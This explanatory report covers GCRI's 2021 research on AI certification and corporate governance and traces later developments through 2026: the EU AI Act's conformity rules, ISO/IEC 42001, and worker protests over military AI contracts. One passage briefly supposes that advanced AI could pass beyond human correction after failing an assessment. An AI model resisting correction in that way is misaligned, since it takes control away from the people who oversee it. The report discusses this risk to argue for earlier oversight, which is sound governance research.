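# GCRI's Research on the Corporate Governance and Certification of AI

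## The institute, the authors and the ideas they started from

In 2021 four researchers published three linked texts on how companies govern artificial intelligence (AI). All three concern how people can steer a company's AI work toward the public interest when profit may pull it elsewhere. A paper on AI certification, the practice of attesting that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated criteria, came out in May, and a survey of the groups able to change how a company handles its AI followed in July. Seth Baum, Jonas Schuett and Peter Cihon worked on both papers, and Moritz Kleinaltenkamp joined them on the certification paper. Baum and Schuett also wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good with limited time and money, urging readers worried about AI's long-term effects to pay more attention to companies.

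Baum co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank with a modest budget, in 2011 and has directed it since. Its staff study extreme risks, including AI, nuclear war, climate change and asteroid impacts. GCRI's web page *Artificial Intelligence* describes a focus on the "social and governance side" of the problem, using ideas from risks that scholars have studied for longer. *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists six grants for AI work from the Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation between 2017 and 2022, totaling $975,000. The same foundation funded the July survey.

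That survey lists Cihon as an independent consultant in San Francisco and Schuett as a member of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Cihon was also an affiliate of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Both men had ties to the industry they studied. Cihon took a job at GitHub, a code-sharing platform that Microsoft owns, after the authors had researched and drafted the survey, and they disclosed this in print. Schuett had just finished an internship at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, when the forum post appeared, and he disclosed that too. These ties matter because Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, are two of the four companies the survey concentrates on, though the authors do report episodes unflattering to both.

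### What corporate governance means

In its narrow sense, corporate governance concerns the relationship between a company's shareholders and its managers. Shareholders provide money that managers decide how to spend, and the managers usually know far more about the business. A manager might use that freedom to expand the company beyond what benefits shareholders, avoid hard decisions or take an excessive salary. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the principals (shareholders) need a way to make their agents (managers) act on their behalf. The usual remedies are boards of directors, shareholder votes and bonuses that rise with the share price.

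Even if the remedies work, a manager who serves shareholders perfectly may still release a harmful AI product if the shareholders get the profit and the harm falls on somebody else. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) therefore uses a much wider definition of corporate governance, which covers how people manage, operate, regulate and finance corporations. It includes a company's legal status, the flow of information inside and outside the company, and the operational decisions of its staff. It also includes government regulation, which many readers would class as public policy. This breadth suits a survey of everyone with influence over a company, but it makes it hard to name any influence that would fall outside corporate governance.

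An old dispute about whom a company is for underlies this work. On the shareholder view, whose best-known advocate was the economist Milton Friedman, managers should maximise profit within the law. Its supporters argue mainly from accountability. They say that profit gives owners one measure by which to judge a manager, while a manager who answers to everybody can justify almost any decision. They also say that voters, through their governments, have a better claim than executives to decide what society needs. Defenders of the stakeholder view reply that a company has obligations to everyone its conduct affects, and that laws and prices fail to account for many of the harms it does them. Economists use the term "negative externalities" for harms that market prices leave out. An example in the July survey is the extra global warming that results when AI companies compete to build more powerful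 systems on ever more hardware.

Cihon and colleagues agree with the stakeholder view that shareholder profit should not be a corporation's sole aim, though they acknowledge that not everyone in the field does. Otherwise they leave the meaning of the public interest open. Readers can understand it as a balance of costs and benefits, what voters prefer, or a matter of rights and duties. People with different politics can therefore use the survey, but it gives them no way to decide whether, for example, a company that turns down a military contract has served the public. The authors concede that guidance for particular decisions would need a more specific conception of the public interest.

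Another recurring concept in the texts is soft law, which consists of standards and expectations that are not binding in themselves but may gain legal effect indirectly. For example, a statute might require developers of medical AI to take reasonable care without defining "reasonable". If an industry group then writes a standard for testing such systems, a court hearing a negligence case may accept compliance with it as reasonable care, which would give companies a legal reason to follow the standard. Cihon and colleagues like this arrangement because industry experts can revise a standard faster than legislators can revise a statute. They also recognize the drawback that a company may escape a fine or a judgment by meeting a standard that its own industry wrote.

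### Counting the projects

The authors' interest in companies came partly from a survey of projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to perform well across a wide range of intellectual tasks, at or above human level. Some researchers expect AGI to solve many of the world's problems, and some fear that humans would lose control of it. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to list every active AGI project and found 45, most of them in universities or companies and almost all in the United States or a country allied with it. Academic teams tended to describe their goal as advancing knowledge, while corporate teams more often said they aimed to benefit humanity and were more likely to work on safety.

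Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the survey with a broader search. Between June and September 2020 they searched project websites, journals, conference proceedings and press articles, and for the first time GitHub and Crunchbase, a database of companies. They counted a project as active if there was public evidence of activity since 2018, such as a paper or a blog post. Their definition of AGI was looser than the one above, requiring reasoning across many domains but not at human level. They classified each project by type of institution, country, size, stated goals, military connections, openness of its code and engagement with safety.

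They found 72 active projects with a presence in 37 countries and lead institutions in 23. Forty-five projects were in corporations, 6 of them publicly traded and 39 private. Another 15 were academic, 6 were in nonprofits and 3 were in governments. Baum and Schuett later quoted these figures in the forum post, where they add up to 69. The full report shows that the total differs from 72 because these figures leave out seven projects with no institution and count four projects twice: OpenAI and SingularityNET as both company and nonprofit, Soar as both university and company, and FLOWERS as both university and government.

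Most of the rise from 45 projects to 72 in three years came from better searching, as Fitzgerald and colleagues showed by applying the new methods to 2017.

| Type of institution | Projects in the 2017 survey | Projects active in 2017, as traced in 2020 | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
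| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Less projects with two types | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total projects** | **45** | **70** | **72** |

The corporate entries grew from 17 to 45, but 21 of the 28 additions came from the wider search and only 7 from change over time. The search may also have favored companies, since 14 of the 29 newly listed private corporations came from Crunchbase, a company database. On these figures, the fall in academic projects from 21 to 15 is real, and the report attributes it mainly to project leaders moving to other work or retiring.

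A count of projects also gives a hobby project the same weight as DeepMind. Thirty of the 72 projects were small, with roughly five full-time staff or fewer. Four were large, with about fifty or more. Two of these were companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, and two were academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out groups that worked only on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) unless a group explicitly aimed at AGI, because deep learning had grown too large to survey project by project and would have dominated the results. This rule excluded a great deal of corporate research.

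As a second piece of evidence for the importance of companies, Cihon and colleagues wrote in the July survey that corporate researchers in the United States had published over 50 per cent more AI papers than academics in 2018. That October, GCRI corrected this error in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), a post announcing the survey, stating that academics publish substantially more. There is still a case for looking at companies, but it rests more on the money and staff of a few large firms than on counts of papers or projects.

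Thirty-eight projects stated humanitarian goals. Three stated that they wanted to make a profit, though 45 belonged wholly or partly to for-profit companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded only explicit statements, and they warn that the real number of profit-seekers is probably higher. On safety, 18 projects had dedicated work under way, 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, and 4 dismissed it. The researchers found no public position for the other 38. Nineteen of the 42 purely corporate projects were at least on record as taking safety seriously, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones. That is a modest point in the companies' favour, although a company selling to the public has more to gain from sounding responsible than a university laboratory does.

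The report also named a condition to watch for, "AGI profit-R&D synergy", in which long-term research toward AGI produces short-term profits. Where it holds, companies will do more of the research and have more reason to resist restrictive rules. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues saw only hints of it. They still concluded that the growing number of private companies made corporate governance more important, whether the pressure came from employees or regulators.

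### The tobacco precedent

Baum had already considered what companies might do to protect such profits. In GCRI's *October Newsletter* of 2018, Baum compared AI with global warming, saying that highly profitable industries drive both risks and that most of the world's largest corporations were in either computing or fossil fuels. Two papers that year developed the comparison, focusing on superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all major respects.

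In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, GCRI introduced the earlier paper as part of an effort to bring lessons from other fields to AI. Its starting point was the tobacco industry's conduct from the 1950s onward. Cigarette makers only had to keep the science on cancer looking unsettled, because governments tend to put off regulating a danger that seems to be in dispute. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with climate change. Baum asked whether AI companies might one day spread doubt about superintelligence to delay regulation. According to GCRI's summary, he found "small hints" of this, with potential for much more if regulation became a serious prospect.

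Baum thought that the tactic could work even better for AI, because many of the people who best understand advanced AI would be the ones building it, whereas scientists outside the tobacco industry established the harm from smoking. Some of the AI companies also own search engines and social networks where the public gets its information. Baum also thought a company might do the opposite and profess concern about superintelligence to look responsible and keep regulators away.

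The analogy is weak in one respect, because tobacco companies disputed a link that strong evidence supported, while superintelligence was still hypothetical in 2018. Many AI researchers doubted it for reasons unrelated to profit, so an observer who hears an executive play down the danger cannot tell from the words alone whether the doubt is honest. Baum accepted this, took no side on whether the sceptics were right, and presented the paper as a warning about what might happen.

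Baum (2018) turned to remedies in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*. The paper defines misinformation broadly enough to include claims made in good faith that later prove false, so in any unresolved debate at least one side is spreading some. A few claims were already clearly misinformation. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI, but Baum could cite the 45 projects that the 2017 survey had found.

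Baum's main advice was to stop false claims early, because correcting them afterwards works poorly. In one line of experiments, psychologists told people a story in which volatile chemicals caused a fire, then told them there had been no such chemicals. The subjects accepted the correction but still cited the chemicals when asked to explain the fire. Threats to reputation looked more promising. In a randomised trial, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent American state legislators letters about how a bad verdict from fact-checkers could damage them, and those who received the letters made significantly fewer false statements. It is uncertain whether corporations would respond as politicians do, though Baum noted that companies need the good opinion of customers, investors and staff.

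Baum expected less from the courts because AI changes too fast for them. The American government sued Philip Morris and other tobacco companies in 1999 for deceiving the public, and the final ruling on appeal came only in 2009, after decades of deception. Employees seemed more promising. In 2018 workers at Google protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google withdrew. Baum acknowledged that the dispute had nothing to do with misinformation, but it was evidence that staff could make an AI company give up profitable work. Three years later Cihon and colleagues used Project Maven as a running example in the July survey.

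## May 2021: how certification could show outsiders what an AI company does

Google's employees could object to Project Maven because they worked inside the company and could find out about it. Customers, regulators and the public seldom have that access. Many AI developers had published ethics principles by 2021, but outsiders could hardly tell whether anyone followed them. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) proposed certification as part of the answer in *AI Certification*. They drew on management research into older certification schemes and reasoned that an accurate certificate tells outsiders something they could not find out alone. The certificate also gives the company a reason to meet the criteria, because the company gets credit for passing and risks exposure if it fails.

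### Who certifies what, and for whom

Certification involves five roles. The object is whatever the certificate describes, and the applicant is the person or organisation that controls the object and wants it certified. An assessor compares the object with the criteria, a certifier issues the certificate, and the audience relies on it. In Cihon and colleagues' example, a corporation (the applicant) develops an AI system (the object). A consulting firm assesses the system, a government agency certifies it, and consumers use the certificate to decide what to buy.

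One party can fill several roles. For example, a company that certifies its own product is both applicant and certifier, and has an interest in passing. Audits and legal liability can limit this conflict of interest without removing it.

The audience needs help because of information asymmetry, the gap between what insiders know and what outsiders can easily find out. A hospital buying a diagnostic system, for example, must pick a good supplier and then check that the supplier keeps to the agreement. Economists call these the selection problem and the monitoring problem. A supplier that knows the hospital can't do either well may charge more without providing anything better.

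Some qualities of an AI system show only over many observations. A person rejected by a lending model sees one decision, for example, while bias is a pattern across thousands. Cihon and colleagues call these qualities credence attributes, and an organised third party can measure them by collecting enough data. Potemkin attributes, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, cannot be seen from outside however long one watches, so an assessor needs access to the company to judge them. They include how thoroughly the company tested a system before release and whether it followed its own ethics principles while building it. The paper lists security under both headings, which is reasonable because outsiders hear of some breaches but cannot inspect the defences.

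In 2021 assessors had few tools for either job. The most mature were standard ways of documenting a model's training data and characteristics. People worried most about fairness, explainability, safety and security, but methods for verifying these were still under development, so a certificate could establish less about them.

### Two ways a certificate can mislead

Symbol-substance decoupling occurs when a certificate misdescribes what it certifies, either because an applicant gets it without meeting the criteria (a false positive) or meets the criteria but doesn't get it (a false negative). False positives harm conduct more, because they let a company collect the reward without changing anything. Critics were already accusing AI companies of "ethics washing", or announcing principles to help their reputations and then ignoring them.

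Cihon and colleagues take two remedies from management research: repeating assessments, and using qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence. An example with invented numbers illustrates why the choice of assessor matters. Suppose 100 companies apply and 60 meet the criteria. A check of the applicants' own paperwork passes 57 of those 60, but also 30 of the other 40, so only 66 per cent of certificate holders comply. An independent audit passes 54 of the 60 and 4 of the 40, so 93 per cent of certificate holders comply. However, the audit rejects six companies that meet the criteria, while the paperwork check rejects three.

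A more accurate check gives companies more reason to comply. Complying raises a company's chance of a certificate from 75 per cent to 95 under the paper check, but from 10 per cent to 90 under the audit. Even with a good audit, the share of certificates that are deserved depends on who applies. If only 20 of the 100 companies complied, an auditor with the same error rates would certify 18 of them and 8 of the other 80, so just 69 per cent of certificate holders would deserve the certificate.

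Cihon and colleagues also recommend making failure more damaging to companies, for instance by teaching customers to avoid those that fail, and requiring companies to build the values behind the criteria into their strategy. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) cites the grievance procedures of sustainability schemes as a further guard against false positives. Cihon and colleagues also warn against burdensome assessments, because companies that would pass may decline to apply. Repeated independent audits are burdensome, and their paper gives no rule for how much accuracy to give up to keep good applicants. Compulsory certification prevents companies from opting out and tends to produce higher compliance, though some research finds voluntary schemes more cost-effective.

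An accurate certificate can still be useless if companies meet its criteria but the criteria do not bring about the goal, a problem called means-ends decoupling. For example, a scheme might require developers to use a dataset with good demographic coverage, and hold them to it after better datasets appear. It might also set a performance standard that benefits users but takes more computing power, and therefore more energy, to meet. Cihon and colleagues call this the "waterbed effect", since pressing down in one place raises the surface in another. Detailed rules may also prevent a developer from adopting a better solution that nobody foresaw.

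Their remedies are to tailor criteria to particular uses, consult people with different expertise about side effects, and rely more on a company's internal culture than on rigid rules. That last remedy makes the first kind of failure more likely, because an auditor can check whether a developer ran a specified test much more reliably than whether its staff care about fairness. Designers of a scheme must also choose its goal, and Cihon and colleagues accept that no choice will please everyone, since AI experts disagree even on whether to prioritize present or long-term problems.

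As evidence that certification can work, the paper cites research on standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Studies of ISO 14001, which covers environmental management, found that certified companies were significantly more likely to have environmental management practices, and that companies with such practices tended to perform better environmentally. Research on the ISO 9000 series, which covers quality management, had similar findings.

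This evidence is correlational and comes from other fields. Companies that already manage their environmental effects well may find it easier to get a certificate. Revenue may also explain part of the pattern, since some of the studies Cihon and colleagues cite found more substantive adoption among firms with higher revenues. Environmental performance is also easier to measure than the fairness of an AI system. The studies make it plausible that certification could improve AI companies' conduct, but we can't estimate from them by how much.

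### Rating seven programmes

Cihon and colleagues then examined seven certification programmes, using public documents and three interviews. They grouped the programmes into four types and rated each. In the table, "coupling" is the opposite of decoupling, so a high rating is good.

| Type of programme | Programmes examined | Feasibility | Symbol-substance coupling | Means-ends coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
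| Self-certification of AI systems | EU White Paper (low-risk systems) | High | Low | Medium |
| Third-party certification of AI systems | EU White Paper (high-risk systems), IEEE, Malta, Turing Certification | Medium | High in the preprint's table, medium in its text | Medium |
| Third-party certification of individuals | Queen's University, Elements of AI | Medium | Low | Low |
| Third-party certification of organisations | Turing Certification, Danish label | Medium | High | Medium |

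The ratings are the authors' judgments. The May 2021 preprint contradicts itself on the rating for third-party certification of AI systems. Its reasons fit "medium" better, because they include the risk that both assessment and enforcement fall short in practice. Certification of organisations is rated higher because auditors have long experience of examining companies. Certification of individuals is rated lowest, partly because knowledge of AI methods goes out of date quickly. The Queen's University course in Canada lasted two days.

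Of the seven, only Elements of AI, a free Finnish civics course with over 500,000 sign-ups, had certified anybody. The others were proposals, were still in development or had not yet taken any applicants. The ratings are therefore mostly predictions about how each design would perform, and they can be partly checked against later events.

#### The European Union

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper proposed mandatory third-party assessment for high-risk AI and, as Cihon and colleagues read it, voluntary self-certification for the rest. In *AI Certification*, an August 2021 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Schuett (2021) called the entry on the White Paper outdated because the Commission had since proposed the AI Act. The Act became law in 2024 and replaced the White Paper's plan with a more lenient one.

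The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the 2024 rules on conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit, assess their own systems. Cihon and colleagues had rated the accuracy of such self-certification low. Biometric systems need assessment by a "notified body", an officially approved outside assessor, unless the developer has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that product law already requires.

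There is a case for starting with self-assessment. Cihon and colleagues had warned that notified bodies lacked the expertise and capacity to assess AI, and compulsory audits by unqualified auditors would produce certificates that gave little assurance. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment later, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies are able to do it. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, finds the Act weak on enforceability and democratic oversight and argues for more independent supervision.

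None of these duties yet applies. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer, including Article 43. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, so soft law acquires legal effect. By October 2026 only one such standard existed, on quality management. In November the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, called for more openness about how the standards are written (*Commission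 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

#### The voluntary schemes

In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had not decided whether an auditor would verify applications for its ethics mark. The IEEE says an independent certifier now reviews the evidence, issues the certificate and adds the product to a registry. The scheme, called CertifAIEd, covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, and the City of Vienna has put a programme through it. Independent review makes the design stronger than the 2021 checklist, but does not by itself establish that certified products behave better.

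By May 2021, almost a year after its launch, Malta's certification scheme had received no applications, though its design seemed strong. It had a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors, and it certified a system only for a specific use. It required most applicants to build in a "harness" to handle specified failures and a "forensic node" to log the system's activity. Australia's chief scientist had proposed the Turing Certification in 2018, modelled partly on Fairtrade, but public discussion of it had ended after 2019. The Danish label for IT security and responsible use of data was still in development, and Cihon and colleagues saw a hazard in having one organisation, funded by certification fees, write the criteria, review the applications and carry out the audits.

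Voluntary schemes depend on customers who want certified products. Three years later, the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* found that market demand was still limited and that it was uncertain whether the coming standards were ready.

### Certifying how a company works

Cihon and colleagues found that several programmes looked at how a developer had built its system, but none certified the process itself, where many Potemkin attributes lie. They noted that ISO had begun work on an AI management standard that might one day fill this gap.

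ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, published that standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. According to CEPA, a policy institute, it requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private firms, not ISO, carry out the audits, and since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those firms.

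Leading developers sought certification. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, announced its certification in January 2025, six months before the standard for auditors appeared. IBM reported that its certification took under three months and found no failures to conform. IBM's management of AI may already have been excellent, but a clean result is informative only if weaker companies fail the same audit, and IBM's account gives no evidence on whether they do. IBM also praised its "trusted, long-term relationship" with the auditor, which has helped it meet other compliance goals. Familiarity can make an audit more thorough, but an auditor who hopes for repeat business also has a reason to be lenient, as does the fee-funded organisation behind the Danish label.

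ISO/IEC 42001 has therefore formally filled the gap, since outside auditors now certify how companies manage their AI. The certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any particular model. ISO/IEC 42001 also does not replace the EU's own quality management standard, EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO/IEC 42001 concerns good governance across an organisation, while EN 18286 concerns the specific duties of companies that supply high-risk systems under the AI Act.

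Recent European work on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models has concentrated on who inside the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the EU's code for such models that deals with severe, large-scale risks. The code requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report turns the requirement to assign responsibilities into a detailed checklist, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries.

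This is a step towards the internal culture that Cihon and colleagues wanted certification to encourage, and an auditor can verify that a named person has a defined job and a budget. But the report is guidance on how developers can organise themselves, and it creates no outside certificate. Developers who follow the code do not gain a legal presumption of compliance either, and the Commission had not asked for a harmonised standard for general-purpose models by October 2026.

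Independent assessors have made more progress with particular applications. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* reports a pilot of third-party certification in the financial industry. According to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, auditors at TÜV Austria, a testing and inspection company, have examined several AI systems already in use. Both efforts fit the advice to tailor criteria to circumstances. That advice is harder to follow for a general-purpose model, which millions of people may use in ways its developer never considered.

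TÜV Austria's work also casts doubt on a claim about the paper's originality. GCRI's *AI Certification* page describes the paper as "what we believe to be the first-ever research study of AI certification", and Schuett's summary repeated the claim without "what we believe to be". But TÜV Austria and a university institute in Linz had published a joint white paper on certifying machine learning in March 2021, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021). In Germany, Heesen and colleagues had discussed the subject a year earlier in *Certification of AI Systems* (2020). A second German paper, which acatech's *Certification of AI* (2020) announced in November 2020, covered when to certify AI systems and by what criteria. The claim is true only if "research study" is defined narrowly enough to exclude all three. Cihon and colleagues could more safely have claimed that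 their contribution was to use management research to explain why certificates succeed or fail.

### When the technology changes

Cihon and colleagues expected technical criteria to become outdated quickly. They suggested that an expert body with a research budget should review the criteria periodically, or that a certification scheme should lapse unless somebody updates it. Criteria about people and institutions, such as ethics training for developers, should last longer. They also considered certifying AI research itself, through boards like those that approve experiments on human subjects, but which would consider the research's effects on society. This is difficult because nobody may know how well a technique will perform until researchers have tried it.

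All these measures depend on people being able to act on an assessor's findings. Cihon and colleagues doubted that this would hold for AI that equals or surpasses humans in many domains, because people might be unable to correct a system that failed its assessment. Certification would have to take place earlier, while humans were still in control. Rival developers could use it to show one another that they were taking safety measures, which might reduce mistrust between them. If national governments were building the systems, an international body might certify their development programmes, much as inspectors monitor biological, chemical and nuclear materials.

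## July 2021: nine groups that can change how a company governs AI

A certificate, or the lack of one, matters only if someone acts on it, such as a customer who buys elsewhere or an investor who sells. In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum identify nine types of actors who can affect how a company handles AI, including those who can apply this kind of pressure. They count managers, workers and investors as internal to the company and the other six types as external.

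The survey is qualitative. Cihon and colleagues describe what each group can do and illustrate it with American and European policy and with cases, mostly about Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. They acknowledge that they chose some of the cases because they were easy to find, and that press reports were essential to the work, so the survey probably misses successes that drew little publicity. Contacts at AI companies told them that workers commonly raise ethical concerns in project meetings, but those conversations leave little record.

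The authors do not rank these opportunities or measure their effects. In its post about the survey, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says that some opportunities are clearly more important than others and that management can often be especially influential, but it leaves evaluation to future research. For example, the survey explains that shareholders can propose a resolution, but not whether the same effort would achieve more at a newspaper or in a legislature. The post includes the October 2021 correction that academics, not companies, publish more AI research. The journal article still contains the original claim, but the mistake does not affect the account of who can influence companies.

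Cihon and colleagues show where influence takes effect using a four-phase lifecycle from an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. First, researchers choose a task, a type of model, performance measures and data. Second, they test the system. Third, the company puts it into production, checks that it complies with regulations and assigns responsibility for it. Fourth, the company operates the system, monitors its effects, and either returns to an earlier phase to fix problems or withdraws it. An effort to influence a company affects its AI systems only if it changes at least one of these phases. Journalists and the public mostly react to products already in use, while research staff have the most freedom in the first phase.

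| Group | Main levers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Set policies, create review procedures and oversight bodies, shape culture through hiring and pay | Published principles may change appearances only |
| Workers | Make design decisions, raise concerns, leak information, sign open letters, walk out, form unions | Managers can punish or dismiss them |
| Investors | Question managers, vote on resolutions, replace directors, sell shares, sue | Resolutions seldom bind, and founders may control the vote |
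| Partners and competitors | Set contract terms, affect a company's reputation, compete for customers, set an example | The largest AI companies can often dictate terms |
| Industry consortia | Pool experience, write best practices and standards | They may lobby for members at the public's expense |
| Nonprofits | Do research, campaign, build coalitions, educate | They lack money, and some take it from AI companies |
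| The public | Choose products, protest, vote | The issues are complex and switching products is hard |
| The media | Investigate, publish leaks, explain technical matters | Budgets are shrinking and early research is hard to see |
| Governments | Make binding rules, use taxes and liability, buy AI systems, support soft law, educate | They act slowly and often enforce weakly |

Some of these groups can influence a company without a public campaign. Insurers, for example, pay for certain kinds of harm caused by an insured company's AI, so they have a reason to demand safeguards and can do so through the insurance contract. They have already made clients adopt cybersecurity frameworks. However, they cannot easily price new or extreme risks. Managers can also appoint outside advisers, with mixed results. Axon, which supplies equipment to police, followed its ethics board's advice not to sell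 them facial recognition. Google launched an external advisory council but soon disbanded it because of an outcry over its members.

### Workers, from Project Maven to the Pentagon deal of 2026

Google's exit from Project Maven in 2018 began when an anonymous source, probably a Google worker, told the technology site Gizmodo about the company's part in the drone programme. Other outlets took up the story, over 3,000 employees signed an open letter, and Google announced that it would leave. According to Cihon and colleagues, this sequence can work because the leak spares other workers the risk of being first to speak publicly, the coverage informs their colleagues, and the letter turns general unease into a specific demand. Managers also had reason to listen because AI specialists were scarce and hard to replace.

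Other letters failed, and the number of signatures does not explain why.

| Subject of the letter | Company | Signatures | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Google | Over 3,000 | Withdrew |
| Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China | Google | Over 1,000 | Ended the project |
| JEDI, a cloud computing contract with the US Department of Defense | Microsoft | Unknown | Kept its bid and explained its policy on military work |
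| Facial recognition for police | Amazon | Hundreds | Kept selling |
| AI for oil extraction | Amazon | About 6,000 | Continued |
| Classified military use of Gemini (2026) | Google | Over 600, later about 1,000 | Signed the contract |

Both successes occurred at Google after leaks to the press. This fits the authors' view that much depends on how receptive managers are, but there are too few cases to separate the effect of Google's culture from that of the leaks.

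The 2026 letter is a second test at the same company. After Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google removed that promise in February 2025. The following year, Google negotiated to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks. On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked the chief executive to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cited a source who said Google signed at four o'clock that afternoon.

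In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan 2026), a former employee who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened technology workers and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists they used to organise. Cihon and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that workers would lose influence if skilled people became easier to find. They also noted that Google had begun moderating its internal forums and had ended the regular meetings at which staff could address executives.

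Google's competitors OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also made refusal harder by accepting similar terms, which let the military use their technology for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The survey treats government purchasing mainly as a way to reward high standards, but here a government used its buying power against a company that wanted to keep restrictions on its product.

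Google's contract says that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to respect those limits. Protest achieved somewhat more at OpenAI. After staff dissent, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

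Some workers left instead. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal and later described the effort in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her decision with a wave of departures over fears that AI might turn against humanity. In one of those departures, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning of human extinction and accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026).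 OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

These resignations drew attention to the companies' conduct, but that reply defended OpenAI's approach and conceded nothing to Robinson. When a worker resigns, the company loses expertise and the worker can speak more freely. But the company also loses a critic who could see what it was doing, and the replacement may worry less. The Maven letter had an advantage over scattered departures because thousands of current Google employees made one demand that managers could grant.

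Even that success had a limited effect on the military. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, it used the Maven Smart System, built on Palantir software, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes an attack that day on a girls' school in Minab that killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports attribute the attack to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

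### Facial recognition and the limits of shareholder power

The campaign to stop companies selling facial recognition to police failed several times before it succeeded. Researchers at Microsoft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found racial and gender biases in such software. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's product, Rekognition, matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots, as Fortune (2020) noted when Amazon changed its policy. Amazon disputed the findings at the time and kept selling the software, despite the ACLU's campaign and the letter from its own staff.

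Next, some shareholders proposed in 2019 that Amazon's board prohibit sales to government agencies. Shareholders proposed a second resolution in 2020, for an independent study of the risks to civil rights. Amazon tried to block the vote, even though the result would not have been binding. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, did not let it, but both resolutions failed.

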